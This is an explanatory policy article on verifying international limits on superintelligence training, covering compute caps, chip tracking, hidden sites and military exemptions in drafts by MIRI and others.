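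The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), has adapted the procedure for a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require the host to open the site within 24 hours. However, every challenge inspection would need the consent of an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of its own bases, which no single state can do under the chemical convention. Drafters could fix this by barring council members from voting on inspections of their own sites.

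### The methods proposed for AI

Most proposals limit the amount of computing a developer may use to train a model, because nobody can measure the model's dangers directly. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but that no one can confidently predict them before training. A computing limit is a rough substitute for the red line, but it has a major advantage for military sites because inspectors can check how much computing was done without knowing what it was for.

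*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into three parts: watching the chips at known sites, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding chips that a state has hidden. The methods for these parts are at very different stages of development.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness | How a secret site defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of large computing sites | Where the chips are | Usable now, with satellites to check the largest sites | The state leaves it off the list |
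| Chip accounting | How many chips exist and who has them | Sales records exist, an international register does not | It uses chips bought earlier, smuggled or made at home |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing takes place | Usable now, but coarse | It has its own generators or sits on a base that uses a lot of power |
| Network taps | What enters and leaves a group of chips | Design stage | Inspectors have nowhere to attach one |
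| Re-running parts of a training run | Whether the developer described the run honestly | Early research | The state declares no run |
| Counters inside chips | How many operations each chip has performed | No working prototype | It uses chips without secure counters |

Chip accounting looks feasible because advanced AI chips depend on so few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates advanced chip fabrication and the packaging that joins chip to memory. A treaty body with staff at those factories could record each new chip and track it to its destination.

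On-site instruments are less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Secure counters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari argues that a treaty should aim for devices that reveal tampering, like the seals the IAEA uses, because no device will withstand a determined state.

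Some laboratory work addresses disguised training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current of an Nvidia H200 chip, including periods when it was secretly training a model while supposedly only running one. These conditions are still far from those in a data center with thousands of chips and a hostile operator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic in and out of a cluster for later checks. With any such device, the host may fear that it leaks secrets, and the inspectors may fear that the host has altered it.

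#### Confirming the size of a training run

A developer could prove how much computing a run used without showing the model to anyone. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprint does not reveal the model, but it would no longer match if someone altered the copy.
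2. The developer declares how many chips it used, for how long, and how many arithmetic operations they performed.
3. The inspectors choose a few short stretches of the run at random.
4. A sealed computer that both sides have examined repeats those stretches and reports only whether the results agree with the developer's record.
5. The inspectors compare the declared total with what the chips could have done in the time. A large gap might conceal a second, undeclared run.

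*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial version of the fourth step, for customers who pay a company to adapt a model. The customer picks which layers and training steps to check, and a secure processor recomputes only those. For a treaty, this method would have to work between governments that expect each other to cheat.

A cruder check is to count chips, which requires no access to the training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a military site with 1,000 chips could not break it within a year, so inspectors would have to count the chips but could leave everything else at the site hidden. They would have to add up the chips at all of a state's military sites, because an officer could carry a half-trained model from one site to another.

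*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors could inspect an army's chips without entering its bases.

#### How small a hidden site could be

Any method that needs an instrument or inspector on site fails if nobody knows where the site is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the treaty's limit is lowered, because smaller sites can then break the rule. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

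The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. The middle column below shows how long a group of chips would need to reach that limit, according to Scher and colleagues. The last column shows the same calculation for a limit a hundred times higher.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
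| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |

At a site that satellites might not notice, a state could break the lower limit in under two weeks but would need more than three years to break the higher one. The higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits more capable models. It would also become less effective over time, because the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years.

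That is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods, which is harder to check than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such research, with a separate group for secret projects. A defence laboratory's classified research would be among the hardest to check.

### How published proposals treat armed forces

The MIRI draft contains no military exemption. Each party promises not to exceed the training limit and to stop everyone in its jurisdiction from exceeding it. Parties must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites within 120 days.

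Armed forces get one concession, which is that the treaty body may monitor sites that are sensitive for national security with more automated equipment and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. Scher and colleagues still insist on some form of check, and admit that other parties might find the special treatment unfair.

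The draft's rules on mid-sized training runs would probably trouble a defence ministry more. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check the training code. The developer must also give the treaty body's staff supervised access to the data. An American laboratory that wanted to train a mid-sized model on classified intelligence reports would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval. The concession on monitoring does not clearly remove that requirement. The treaty body could grant special permission for work it considers safe, but the draft's examples are safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

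Finke's paper on limiting frontier AI imagines an agreement among NATO members and China, and its recommendations do not distinguish military from civilian developers. Finke proposes that the agreement end after five years unless the parties accept conditions for relaxing the limit or extend the agreement by two years. If they fail to agree, the limit no longer binds anyone. The fourth sample clause has the opposite effect because only the military exemption expires, so a failure to agree extends the limit to militaries.

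An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), lists avoiding an AI arms race among its aims. A cap that exempted armed forces could hardly achieve that.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* deals only with armed forces and proposes no treaty text. The paper argues that the time for binding AI arms control may not have come, because countries are still working out how AI fits into their security policy. It suggests starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting anyone's weapons. The MIRI authors include a similar step in the staged path they sketch, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres, before accepting any limits. Those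 reports would resemble the declarations in the conditional exemption.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including MIRI's, and found that two offered no method for detecting hidden chips. Their comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out objections based on sovereignty, which would cause most military resistance.

### Would a state simply hide its programme?

Even if every state declared its large sites and admitted inspectors, one of them could still train a forbidden model at a hidden site. The honest states would then have given up an advantage for nothing. The Soviet germ weapons programme makes this fear reasonable, and promises do little to ease it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use far more powerful AI to threaten their survival. The reward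 for breaking such a promise may come to exceed any penalty, and leaders may be replaced or change their minds. A promise not to run a secret programme has the same weaknesses.

Detection is a partial answer, since it does not have to be certain to deter a government. If a hidden site had a 20 percent chance of being exposed each year, the chance of exposure within five years would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If the yearly chance were 5 percent, it would be 23 percent. Both yearly figures are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

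The Soviet biological weapons programme hid its true size for about fifteen years, which gives some support to pessimists about verification. But military AI may be easier to check, because frontier systems need chips from a handful of manufacturers, while germs can grow in any well-equipped laboratory. Even a secret AI programme probably bought its chips through a channel that left records.

Those records have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which also makes its own chips. They recommend whistleblower protection and asylum as a supplement, and concede that foreign intelligence may be unable to see inside military facilities. *Could Underwater Data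 Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal chips hidden on the seabed.

Secrecy also creates obstacles, though money is the smallest of them. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, less than a modern fighter aircraft. Researchers are harder to replace, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only around 5,000, of whom perhaps just hundreds are critical to frontier work. Rivals would probably notice if many of them disappeared into government service. A secret programme would also lose the open help of the companies that now supply armed forces with their best models. These obstacles will shrink if AI systems take over more of the research.

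A military exemption deals with hidden programmes only by making them lawful, which lets states run them openly, on a larger scale and with commercial partners. Even if some states evade a ban, military programmes can still end up smaller and slower than they would under an exemption. States that comply are worse off under the ban only if a small secret programme is enough to give a state that cheats a decisive lead.

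How much verification a military red line needs depends on what a state could gain by secretly breaking it. A state that secretly built an unstoppable system would endanger itself first and gain little over its rivals, so a ban on such systems could work even with imperfect inspection. A state that secretly built a self-improving system might expect to gain a great deal, so negotiators would need much stronger verification before they could ask armies to accept a ban on those.

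Withdrawal rights give honest states some protection, because they can leave if they discover that a rival is cheating. Finke's four months' notice is meant to let a state respond quickly to a competitor. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or destroy its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. That would keep a state from racing ahead by leaving the treaty, but it would also punish a state that left because another had cheated, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China signing a treaty with these terms.

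A better protection may already exist in general treaty law. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend a treaty between itself and a violator if the violator's serious breach has specially affected it. Drafters could therefore require long notice for an ordinary withdrawal and still let a victim of cheating respond quickly. The victim would need evidence that convinced other governments. It would have to show that a large undeclared site existed if the treaty had a conditional exemption, or what had been running inside the site if the treaty banned unstoppable systems.
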